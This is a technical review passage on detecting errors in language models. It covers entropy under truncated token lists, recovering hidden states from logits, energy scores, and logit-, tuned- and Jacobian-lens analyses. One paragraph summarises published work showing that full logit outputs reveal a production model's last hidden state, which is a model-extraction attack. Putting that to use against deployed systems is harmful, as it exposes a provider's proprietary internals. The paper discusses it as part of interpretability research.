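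Its size is harder to determine. With 5% of the probability missing and a vocabulary of 150,000, the tail term can reach $0.05 \times \ln 150{,}000$, or about 0.6, and $H_2$ adds another 0.2. *AdaKP* notes that 0.6 is more than the typical entropy differences the method has to detect. This worst case occurs only if the missing probability is spread evenly over the entire vocabulary, which is unlikely.

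The error also depends on which tokens the model could have produced. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) points out that many systems sample only from, say, the 50 most likely tokens. If the interface lists 20 of them, only 30 relevant tokens are missing. Those 30 omit the most entropy when they share the missing probability evenly. With 5% missing, that maximum is 0.32, compared with 0.75 for a vocabulary of 150,000.

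Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, measured how much probability these lists cover in 12 language models. The top token held 57–65%, the top ten 93–99%, and the top 20 95–99.7%. They conclude that entropy from 20 tokens closely approximates entropy from the full vocabulary. That is reasonable for an average over a trace, but much less so for Chen and colleagues' score, which is the highest value in the trace. If coverage were 99.5% at 99 steps and 50% at one, the average would still be about 99%, but the poorly covered step would likely be the most uncertain and therefore determine the score.

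Shapiro and colleagues also trained a detector of factual and reasoning errors on these lists. Its F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, rose from 0.593 with one log probability per token to 0.658 with 10 and 0.670 with 20. The gain from 10 to 20 was smaller, but they did not test longer lists.

### Divergence from an incomplete list

Truncation can raise or lower the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, whose probabilities are (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) at one step and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) at the next. The full distributions overlap a good deal, and their divergence is 0.11. An interface that lists only the top two tokens would show the first two at one step and the last two at the next. The lists share no tokens, so the divergence rises to its maximum of 0.69.

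The divergence computed from the listed tokens can also fall to zero. This happens if both steps list the same two tokens at 0.5 and 0.3. But the remaining 0.2 of probability may have moved to a completely different set of unlisted tokens, in which case the true divergence is $0.2 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.14.

Adding divergence to entropy can hide both errors. In the four-token example, truncation lowers the second step's entropy from 1.28 to 0.68 and raises the divergence from 0.11 to 0.69. Their sum, the instability signal, barely changes, from 1.39 with all four tokens to 1.38 with two. The near-match is a coincidence of these numbers, but it is a reason to check the two components separately, since a stable sum doesn't show that either one is accurate.

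### The 100-trace run and the timing of peaks

Chen and colleagues ran one experiment on full logits, to support their claim that a model can recover from an early peak in instability, which they call corrective, but seldom from a late one, which they call destructive. They divided the step at which each trace peaked by the length of the trace, counting a result below 0.25 as early and one above 0.5 as late.

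The run covered 100 GSM8K traces from Llama 3.2 1B. Accuracy was 0.46 for the 57 traces with early peaks, 0.35 for the 29 in between, and 0.14 for the 14 with late peaks. Two of the 14 late traces were correct, and the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 2% to 43%. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the difference between the early and late groups. If one more late trace had been correct, the p-value would have been 0.13.

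The ordering held when Chen and colleagues changed the thresholds, with gaps of 0.23 to 0.41 between early and late accuracy. Each threshold setting regroups the same 100 traces, so the sweep shows that the result doesn't depend on one cutoff but adds no new evidence. With a late threshold of 0.6, the late group has eight traces, one of which has a correct answer.

A more useful control is to look for the peak only within the first 50 steps, so that a late peak no longer means the trace is about to end. Accuracy was 0.54 for the 13 traces that peaked in the first quarter of that window, 0.47 for the 34 that peaked in the second quarter, and 0.28 for the 53 that peaked later. Earlier peaks still go with higher accuracy, but the difference between the first and last groups has a p-value of about 0.10.

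Chen and colleagues also say that timing matters when peaks are equally high. Their evidence is a figure that rescales individual traces to comparable heights. Rescaling doesn't control for original height, so the late peaks may have been higher originally. Comparing early and late peaks within narrow bands of height would test the claim, but 14 late traces are too few to divide up.

They also back the timing claim with a theorem that a model which enters a good line of reasoning too late will probably fail. But the theorem assumes that late entry probably leads to failure, and the proof only averages over that assumption, so the theorem restates the hypothesis and isn't evidence for it.

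The timing effect is plausible enough to follow up, but the sample is small. Truncation can't explain the effect, since the run used the full vocabulary. But the run doesn't validate the main result, that higher peaks predict wrong answers, because Chen and colleagues report only accuracy by peak position for that run. They don't identify any AUROC for peak height as coming from the full vocabulary.

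The run also differs from the 300-problem run used for most of the other controls. About 38% of its 100 answers were correct, compared with 12.3% in the larger run, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence about truncation.

### Changing the number of listed tokens

Chen and colleagues shortened the stored lists and recomputed the peak-height score on the same traces. In the 300-problem Llama run, the AUROC was 0.626 with 10 tokens, 0.635 with 20 and 0.657 with 50. On the full GSM8K test set, they used lists of up to 100 tokens.

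| Model | k = 20 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.653 | 0.662 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.691 | 0.698 | 0.700 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.684 | 0.689 | 0.691 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.717 | 0.716 | 0.715 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.639 | 0.641 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.642 | 0.644 | 0.644 |

Going from 50 tokens to 100 never changes the AUROC by more than 0.003. Differences elsewhere in the paper are larger. For Llama 3.2 3B, the AUROC is 0.687 in the main results but 0.698 in this table, though both should use 50 tokens. The small change from 50 to 100 tokens is the paper's best evidence that truncation does little harm to the detector, but applying it to the full vocabulary is still an extrapolation. The rest of the vocabulary is about a thousand times longer than the list, and the omitted tokens could matter most at the few steps that determine the scores.

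The paper does not compare scores for the same traces with and without truncating the vocabulary. This comparison would take little compute on an open-weight model. Researchers could generate one trace for each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, with a token limit high enough for the solutions to finish, and compute entropy and divergence at every step from both the top 50 tokens and the whole vocabulary. They wouldn't need to store the full distributions, because each calculation uses only the current step and the one before.

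The key result would be the difference between the two AUROCs, with an interval from resampling problems while keeping each trace's two scores together. If the whole interval was within 0.01 of zero, truncation at 50 would not matter for the detector. It would also help to know how often the peak moves to a different step and how much probability is missing there.

The same data would test Chen and colleagues' suggestion that divergence alone predicts almost nothing because of truncation. If they are right, divergence over the whole vocabulary should predict errors better. Their 100 full-vocabulary traces already allow a rough version of this test, although an AUROC from 38 correct and 62 wrong answers has a margin of error of about 0.11 either way.

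### Recovering the last hidden state

Full logits contain far more than is needed to compute entropy. The logits $z$ are the product of the unembedding matrix $W$ and the normalised last hidden state $h$, so each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$. Log probabilities preserve this structure. As Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Sigsoftmax*, write it, taking the logarithm of a softmax subtracts one constant from every logit:

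$$\ln p_i = z_i - c, \qquad c = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The difference between any two log probabilities therefore equals the difference between the two logits, and $c$ cancels.

A model with four tokens and a two-number hidden state is small enough to solve by hand. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad h = \begin{pmatrix} 2\\ 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad z = Wh = \begin{pmatrix} 2\\ 1\\ 3\\ 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

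Here $c$ is 3.49, and the log probabilities are −1.49, −2.49, −0.49 and −2.49. An observer who knows $W$ but not $h$ can subtract the first from the third, which gives $(h_1 + h_2) - h_1 = 1$, so $h_2 = 1$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $h_1 - h_2 = 1$, so $h_1 = 2$. The fourth token is redundant, so it provides a check. The first log probability minus the fourth should equal $h_2$, and it does.

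An observer who doesn't know $W$ can still record the two differences, $h_1 - h_2$ and $h_2$, at every step, and these are the hidden state in another coordinate system. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson and colleagues independently showed that complete outputs from commercial models reveal the last hidden state up to an unknown linear map. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) note in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* that the result covers essentially all modern language models, since they all compute their logits this way.

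A linear probe trained on the recovered state can make the same predictions as one trained on the original, even though the map between the two states is unknown. The probe takes a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers, and a different set of weights on the recovered state's numbers can produce the same sum.

A top-k list can leave the hidden state undetermined. If the interface in the example returns only the two most likely tokens, the third and the first, and the observer rescales their probabilities to sum to one, those probabilities give only the difference between the two tokens' logits. That difference fixes $h_2$ at 1, but $h_1$ could be anything above 1, since below that the second token would displace the first from the list.

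At realistic sizes, twenty log probabilities leave most of the hidden state undetermined. Carlini and colleagues give 4,096 as the hidden size of LLaMA 7B, whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Twenty log probabilities yield 19 differences, and so 19 linear equations for 4,096 unknowns. If the list hasn't been rescaled, the total missing probability adds one nonlinear equation. Every unlisted token ranks below the twentieth, which further narrows the range of possible hidden states. The hidden state could still change in at least 4,076 directions without altering the list. With $W$ known, 4,097 suitably chosen log probabilities would be enough to determine all 4,096 numbers.

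A full-logit control starts with logits that carry the same information as the last hidden state, then reduces them to one entropy and one divergence per step. If those two numbers don't predict an error, the logits may still contain a sign of it. Training a classifier on all the logits, or on the last hidden state, could test for this.

### The energy score

One quantity that needs the logits themselves is the *energy score*. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) introduced it as a way for classifiers to recognise inputs unlike their training data. At the standard temperature of 1, it is

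$$E = -\ln \sum_i e^{z_i},$$

which is $-c$, the constant from the previous equation with its sign reversed. Logits of 10, 7 and 6 give an energy of −10.07, while 15, 12 and 11 give −15.07. Both sets produce the same probabilities, so no entropy or divergence can distinguish them.

In one example from the 2020 paper, an image classifier gave a top probability of 1.0 for a familiar picture and 0.99 for an unfamiliar one, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. *Semantic Energy* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, replacing normalised probabilities with logits to distinguish answers that entropy cannot.

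The energy and the top probability are related by

$$\ln p_{\max} = z_{\max} + E.$$

This identity proves only that energy contains something the top probability lacks, although *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) offers it as a proof that energy is the better score. Whether the extra part predicts errors has to be tested, and there is some reason to doubt that it does, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and so doesn't directly favour any value of the constant.

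Users of an interface that returns only log probabilities can't compute the energy, even from a complete list. Someone who also knows $W$ usually can, by solving for the hidden state and multiplying it by $W$ again. In the four-token example, this recovers the original logits and an energy of −3.49. The method fails if some change to the hidden state raises every logit equally, because such a change leaves the log probabilities the same.

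### The divergence theorem

Chen and colleagues' theorem, introduced in the previous section, gives a minimum divergence for a given change in the hidden state. Turned around, it gives a maximum change for a given divergence:

$$\lVert h_t - h_{t-1}\rVert^2 \le \frac{8 D_t}{\kappa^2\sigma^2}.$$

A small divergence would thus imply a small internal change, if the constants were large enough, but the instability score looks for large divergences.

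A larger internal change can produce a much smaller divergence, as in a model with two tokens, a hidden state of one number $h$, and logits $10h$ and $-10h$. If $h$ moves from 0.5 to −0.5, the model switches from near-certainty about one token to near-certainty about the other, and the divergence is about 0.69. If $h$ moves from 0.5 to 5, the internal change is four and a half times as large, but the divergence is only about 0.00002 because the model was already almost certain and remains so.

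The constants aren't large enough even for the direction that the theorem covers, because $\kappa$ can't exceed one divided by the vocabulary size. This limit follows from the definition of $\kappa$ as the smallest eigenvalue, anywhere on the straight path between the two steps' logits, of the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, which describes how small changes in the logits alter the probabilities. The definition leaves out the direction in which all logits rise by the same amount, because that doesn't change the probabilities.

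The eigenvalues of this matrix add up to $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, which is at most $1 - 1/V$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The excluded direction contributes zero, so the other $V-1$ eigenvalues average at most $1/V$, and the smallest of them, $\kappa$, is therefore at most $1/V$. It equals $1/V$ only when every token is equally likely. $\kappa$ is also no larger than the mean of the two smallest probabilities in the vocabulary, which are tiny when the model is confident.

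In the most favourable case, there are 100,000 equally likely tokens and $\kappa = 10^{-5}$. A divergence of 0.0001 means the output has hardly changed, but the theorem then guarantees only that the logit vector has moved by at most 2,828. This would allow every logit to move by about 9. A shift of 9 in a single logit multiplies a token's odds by about 8,000, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

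$\sigma$ must also be positive, which means that every relevant change in the hidden state must change the logits. This can't hold for the state before the final normalisation, because two states that differ only in length give practically the same logits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and may fail in general.

Chen and colleagues also state a version of the bound for top-k lists, but the proof applies only when both lists contain exactly the same tokens. In that case, the bound could be much more informative than the full-vocabulary one, since with 50 tokens $\kappa$ could be as high as 0.02, making $\kappa^2/8$ several million times larger than with 100,000. The proof requires every probability to be positive, because no finite logit gives a probability of zero, but Chen and colleagues compare two lists by combining their tokens and assigning zero to any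 token missing from one of them. In their data, the top-ten lists at the peak step and the step before shared less than a fifth of their tokens, so the proof doesn't apply at the steps that determine the score. Replacing the zeros with a tiny number such as $10^{-12}$ would make every probability positive, but $\kappa$ could then be no larger than about $10^{-12}$, making the bound less informative than the full-vocabulary one.

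### Measurement error and meaning

Apart from the theorem, a full-logit control tests for measurement error at the output. It can show that an entropy of 0.94 should have been 1.86, or that a jump in divergence came from using only a short list of tokens. It cannot show whether a jump in divergence means that reasoning has broken down. The shuffling test and the comparison with entropy alone provide evidence about that, and neither needs the full vocabulary.

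The control also doesn't help with stable-but-wrong failures, because recomputing their entropy from every token in the vocabulary only confirms that it is low. The correct answer may have been the leading candidate at some earlier layer, but the logits reflect only the sum of all the layers' contributions, which doesn't show what each layer added.

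## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens

A model that confidently answers 588 may have favoured 578 at an earlier layer. The *logit lens* is the simplest way to check. It takes the last step of the computation, normalisation followed by the unembedding matrix, and applies it to the hidden state from an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

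The logit lens gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped after layer $\ell$. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The method requires the model's weights but no training.

The final hidden state is the state at layer $\ell$ plus everything the later layers add:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{m=\ell+1}^{L} F_m,$$

where $F_m$ is the contribution of layer $m$. The lens sets the sum to zero.

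### One answer token, layer by layer

Suppose a model has 32 layers, two-dimensional hidden states, and a vocabulary of three tokens: "578", "588" and "the". The rows of its unembedding matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and its normalisation scales every vector to a length of 5. The prompt is 347+231, and the hidden states are invented.

| After layer | Hidden state | Normalised | Logits | "578" | "588" | "the" |
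|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−4, 3) | −4, 3, 4 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 20 | (8, 6) | (4, 3) | 4, 3, −4 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 32 | (12, 16) | (3, 4) | 3, 4, −3 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

The model answers 588 with a probability of 0.73. Its output doesn't show that 578 had the same probability 12 layers earlier, and the entropy is almost identical at the two layers.

The table also shows that a falling probability is easy to misread. Layers 21 to 32 added (4, 10) to the hidden state. This raised the number that supports 578 from 8 to 12 and the number that supports 588 from 6 to 16, and normalisation then shrank both. The logit for 578 fell from 4 to 3 even though the later layers had added support for it. A correct answer can therefore lose its lead without any layer removing it, because another answer gained more support.

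Using the logit lens on the 48-layer version of GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the earliest layers often decoded to nonsense, the next ones to words of roughly the right type, and the middle ones to good guesses that later layers refined. Some predictions appeared much later. For example, when a sentence repeated an earlier phrase and the next word had to be "plasma" again, "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

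### Why early layers decode badly

The lens assumes that early hidden states use the same coordinates as the last one, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its hidden states at every layer without losing information, and the lens would then return nonsense. However, each layer only adds to its input, and training usually penalises large weights, both of which favour small, gradual changes within one set of coordinates.

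Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but failed on several other model families. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

Even readings that looked sensible were biased towards certain tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many positions and compared them with the average final output. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

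One cause is that later layers make an average contribution whatever the text is, and the unembedding matrix was trained on hidden states that include it. If the later layers of the tiny model always added about (5, 0), for instance, leaving this out would bias every early reading against 578. The coordinates also change with depth. A few dimensions vary far more than the rest, and they are unevenly distributed across layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4. Even without these outliers, the correlations between dimensions change from layer to layer.

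The *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, corrects for both problems by learning a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot \mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)).$$

The vector supplies the missing average contribution, and the matrix translates between coordinates. Training on ordinary text adjusts both to minimize the KL divergence between $p_\ell$ and the model's final distribution. It doesn't use the correct next token, so it doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks. The unembedding matrix stays fixed, which keeps the lens small. For a model with the dimensions of gpt-oss-120b, the lens matrix for each layer would have about 8 million numbers, whereas a new unembedding matrix for each layer would have 579 million.

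The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. They found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens's output, erased each one, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89.

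However, the tuned lens has a drawback for diagnosing errors because it is trained to match the model's final output. If later layers regularly replaced right answers with wrong ones in the training text, the lens would learn to make the same replacement and could hide the fact that an earlier layer had the right answer. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) similarly objects that a fitted map picks up what later layers usually compute from a state as well as what the state already contains. Such a map could turn a clue into the answer that usually follows from it, so *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, an explainer on the site Oliver's Notes, seems to go too far in arguing that the map can only realign a prediction, not create one.

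The extra training also doesn't always help. *LatentLens* (2026) compared the tuned lens with the logit lens on image tokens inside language models, counting how many readings people could interpret. The tuned lens was 1.8 percentage points better for one of four model pairs and worse for the other three.

A newer correction is the *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic described in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It replaces $h_\ell$ with $J_\ell h_\ell$, where

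$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

This matrix measures how, on average over a thousand prompts, a tiny change to the hidden state at position $t$ alters the final hidden state at that position and later ones. The lens can therefore detect words the model may write later, as well as the next token. Its readings are still noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and it detects only concepts that correspond to a single token.

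*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. It attributes most of the measured advantage over the logit lens to including later positions, and it predicts many false positives. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a LessWrong post, reports that replication failed on a much smaller model.

### What a reading shows

If 578 ranks first at layer 20, the hidden state already favours it in the coordinates that the output layer uses. This is more than a probe shows. The logit lens needs no fitting, but researchers fit a probe to labelled examples, so the probe can find the answer in any direction, including one that has no effect on the output, and may do part of the calculation itself.

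A logit lens reading doesn't show that the model uses the top-ranked token. In *PatchLens*, which describes a tool for showing non-experts how models work, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. The model may also rely on information that never appears among the top tokens.

One of their examples shows how to test whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the hidden state at the word "Tower" after layer 20. Copying this state into the same layer of a second run, on the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". This procedure, called *activation patching*, showed that the copied state was enough to change the answer. The lens's top token, "France", was a poor guide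 to what the change would be.

A missing token is also weak evidence. Gemma 2 9B writes 578 one digit at a time, so the lens could show at most a "5" at the first prediction. The other digits may already be present in a form the lens can't decode.

### Correct answers that lose out in later layers

The lens is most useful for diagnosis if it reveals correct answers that never reach the output. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early demonstration of this in *Overthinking the Truth*. They asked 11 models to classify texts, for instance by sentiment or topic, after showing them up to 40 labelled examples. In misleading prompts, all the examples of each class carried the label of the same wrong class.

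In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and misleading examples. The two accuracies then diverged sharply, at nearly the same layer for almost every dataset. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy fell with misleading examples. The table gives average accuracy (%) on 14 datasets for the full model and with its late layers switched off, which amounts to a logit-lens reading.

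| Model | Misleading examples, full model | Misleading examples, late layers off | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

The gain for GPT-J is large, but the other two are small relative to standard errors of about 1.5 points. In GPT-J, switching off only the late attention heads raised accuracy to 47.6%, while switching off only the late MLPs left it at 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to heads that copy labels from earlier examples. Removing five of these heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and misleading prompts by 38.9% on average. Belrose and colleagues later used the tuned lens and found the same rise and fall in BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

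These are old models, and their errors came from imitating the prompt. A model that adopts 40 consistent labels has arguably understood the prompt correctly. The experiment shows that an intermediate layer can give better answers than the output, but it used prompts designed to mislead.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in prompts without misleading examples. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word, and took the most probable next token as the answer. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often across their 10,000 prompts, so guessing would score 33%, and the models did little better. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama base models spread their answers almost evenly. Instruction-tuned versions scored around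 40%.

The models' hidden states contained much better information about the count. At the last token of the word, linear probes recovered it with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, including for words not in the probes' training data. They could do this whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. In Qwen2.5 3B, probe accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer.

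Datta and colleagues then applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. At each layer, they subtracted the probability of the correct count from the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. This gap grew in the last layers. They report that the final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5 3B and 7% in Llama 3.2 3B. In Qwen, they attribute a shift of about 4% to the second-to-last MLP, 9% to the last layer's attention heads, and 8% to the last layer's MLP. In Llama, nearly all the shift came from the last MLP.

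They conclude that models often compute the right count and then suppress it. But a probe trained to count letters can do the counting itself if the hidden state contains the word's spelling, so its success doesn't show that the model had counted anything.

The gap also grows partly because of how they measured it. They included only wrong answers, so the gap had to be positive at the last layer. And because the gap is a difference between probabilities, it grows whenever the lens's distribution becomes more concentrated. For example, if "1" and "2" have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 at a middle layer and 0.60 and 0.30 at the last, the gap rises from 0.01 to 0.30, although "1" is twice as likely as "2" at both layers. A useful control would be prompts whose correct answer is "1". If Qwen's last layer boosts "1" as much on those prompts, the boost doesn't depend on the count.

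Datta and colleagues got more direct evidence from activation patching. They took the activation of one attention head in Qwen's last layer from a run on the original prompt and inserted it into a run on an altered prompt. This should have moved the output towards the original answer, but it moved the output away by 10 to 15% of the difference between the two runs. At least one late component therefore seems to push the output away from the correct count. All of these results concern answers given in a single prediction, and the task is much easier for a model that first spells out the word.

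### When a model settles on an option

If later layers often overturn correct answers, a model's choice should remain unsettled until near the final layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, tested when multiple-choice answers settle. They gave four models 100 four-option questions from each of four datasets and had them answer with a letter and no written reasoning. They used the logit lens to rank the letters A to D at every layer, and defined the *hard decision layer* as the one where the average rank of the model's final choice improved most.

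For a given model, this layer was nearly always the same on all four datasets. The number of options didn't affect it, and fine-tuning changed it in only one of eight cases. The table gives accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions.

| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy from it onwards | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
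| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The paper is inconsistent about whether the middle two accuracies are averages over several layers or values from the single layers on either side of the jump.

In Qwen3 4B, the model's final choice already had an average rank between 1.01 and 1.09 at layer 25, so most of its wrong choices were in place by then and the remaining 11 layers seldom changed them. In Llama, the average rank was between 1.42 and 1.97, which leaves more room for changes. These changes raised accuracy on three datasets. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, accuracy fell from 0.41 after the decision layer to 0.32 at the end, but with 100 questions this could easily be chance.

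The model may have computed its answer before the sudden jump. Accuracy near 25% in the earlier layers could mean that the model had not yet computed an answer, or that the answer was not yet in the output layer's coordinates. The logit lens can't distinguish these cases, but patching could. Researchers could copy a hidden state from before the jump into a run with a different correct option and check whether the model's answer changes to the option that was correct in the original run.

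An average over 100 questions can also hide differences between them. For each question, Belrose and colleagues measured how many layers Pythia 12B needed before its top answer stopped changing. On all 11 tasks in their results, questions that needed more layers tended to be those whose answers had settled later in training, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. Answers to harder questions therefore seem to settle in later layers, even if the average shows one sharp drop.

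Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also tried the method on GSM8K solutions, reading the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th generated tokens. In Qwen, the top token again stabilised around layer 25, but the pattern was less clear. Most tokens in a written solution aren't part of the answer, so these readings don't show when the model reaches its result.

### Predicting errors from lens readings

Lens readings can also serve as input to an error detector. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested this on six models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, using TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. For every layer and token position, they recorded the entropy of the lens's distribution and the rank and log probability of the token the model actually produced. They also recorded whether that token was among the most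 likely tokens that together hold a given share of the probability, such as 90%. They gave all these values to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

They compared this detector with three baselines. The first always predicted the more common outcome, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The second used the model's own rating of its confidence from 0 to 100, given either before or after answering. The third was a random forest trained on the hidden state at the first token, from whichever layer worked best. The table shows AUROCs and uses the confidence ratings given after answering.

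| Model | TriviaQA: stated confidence | TriviaQA: hidden state | TriviaQA: logit lens | MMLU: stated confidence | MMLU: hidden state | MMLU: logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.783 | 0.647 | 0.790 | 0.590 | 0.740 | 0.798 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.512 | 0.631 | 0.847 | 0.501 | 0.684 | 0.771 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.537 | 0.647 | 0.835 | 0.560 | 0.576 | 0.767 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.592 | 0.616 | 0.747 | 0.557 | 0.736 | 0.843 |
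| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.736 | 0.774 | 0.826 | 0.562 | 0.728 | 0.939 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.687 | 0.735 | 0.812 | 0.629 | 0.733 | 0.711 |

The lens features had the highest AUROC in every comparison except MMLU with Qwen2.5 3B. The tuned lens, tested on the three Llama models, did no better than the logit lens. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B's own confidence rating was nearly as good as either lens.

The highest figure, 0.939, calls for some caution because it exceeds the limit given by Althoubi's formula for multiple-choice tests, which assumes random guessing. Qwen2.5 7B answered about 69% of the MMLU questions correctly, and at that accuracy the formula would limit any detector to about 0.926. Sampling error could explain the excess, but only if the detector separated known answers from guesses almost perfectly. It is more likely that the model's wrong answers weren't random guesses.

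The comparison with hidden states is uneven because the lens features covered all layers and positions, while the hidden-state classifier had only one layer and one token. A random forest is also a poor choice for raw hidden states, because each split in a tree uses a single number and the useful information may be spread across thousands. These results therefore don't show that lens features are better than a well-designed probe.

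Liu and colleagues also tested whether the intermediate layers matter. For every model, a classifier that used all layers except the last had a higher AUROC than one that used only the last, but it also had many more features, one set for each layer. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the gain came from information in the intermediate layers or from the larger number of features. In the classifier that used every layer, the most important features were the final layer's entropy and the log probability of the chosen token, both of which come from the model's ordinary output.

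A detector can work well with a single layer if it uses the whole hidden state. Belrose and colleagues trained detectors on Pythia 12B to recognise prompts containing an instruction to give a wrong answer. They compared a detector based on tuned-lens readings across layers with a standard outlier test on the whole hidden state at one middle layer. Both had an AUROC of 0.98 or more on five of nine tasks. On the other four, the outlier test was clearly better on two, the tuned-lens detector on one, and their best scores were equal on the last.

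### Depth compared with more final logits

To separate depth from the number of features, one can compare lens readings with equally many logits from the last layer. Fedzechkina and colleagues did this in the yes-or-no experiment on images described earlier. They trained probes on four kinds of input:

- the hidden state from the best layer;
- a trajectory made of the tuned lens's logits for "yes" and "no" at every layer;
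- the same number of logits from the final layer;
- those final logits as a commercial interface might return them, with every value outside the top 20 replaced by the lowest visible one.

The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B with linear probes. The first four rows are accuracies, and the last is an average error, so lower is better in that row.

| Property to recover | Baseline | Best hidden state | Tuned-lens trajectory | Equally many final logits | Simulated top 20 |
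|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the queried object | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Material of the queried object | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Size of the queried object | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Whether a photograph also contains a person | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Number of background objects (error) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.58 |

The final logits were at least as informative as the trajectory about the object in the question, and much more informative about its colour. The trajectory was slightly more informative about the background. This advantage grew with a small neural network that could use the order of the layers, which raised the trajectory's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.90 for the presence of a person and reduced its error from 1.13 to 0.94 for the number of objects. Fedzechkina and colleagues used this network only on trajectories,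 so part of the gain may come from the network being a stronger probe.

Using more final logits also narrowed the gap. With 13 final logits for every layer in the model, accuracy at detecting a person reached 0.92, close to the hidden state's 0.94. With 15 per layer, the error in counting objects fell to 0.84. The top-20 restriction reduced performance far more, and even with the larger set of tokens, accuracy at detecting a person was no higher than 0.58.

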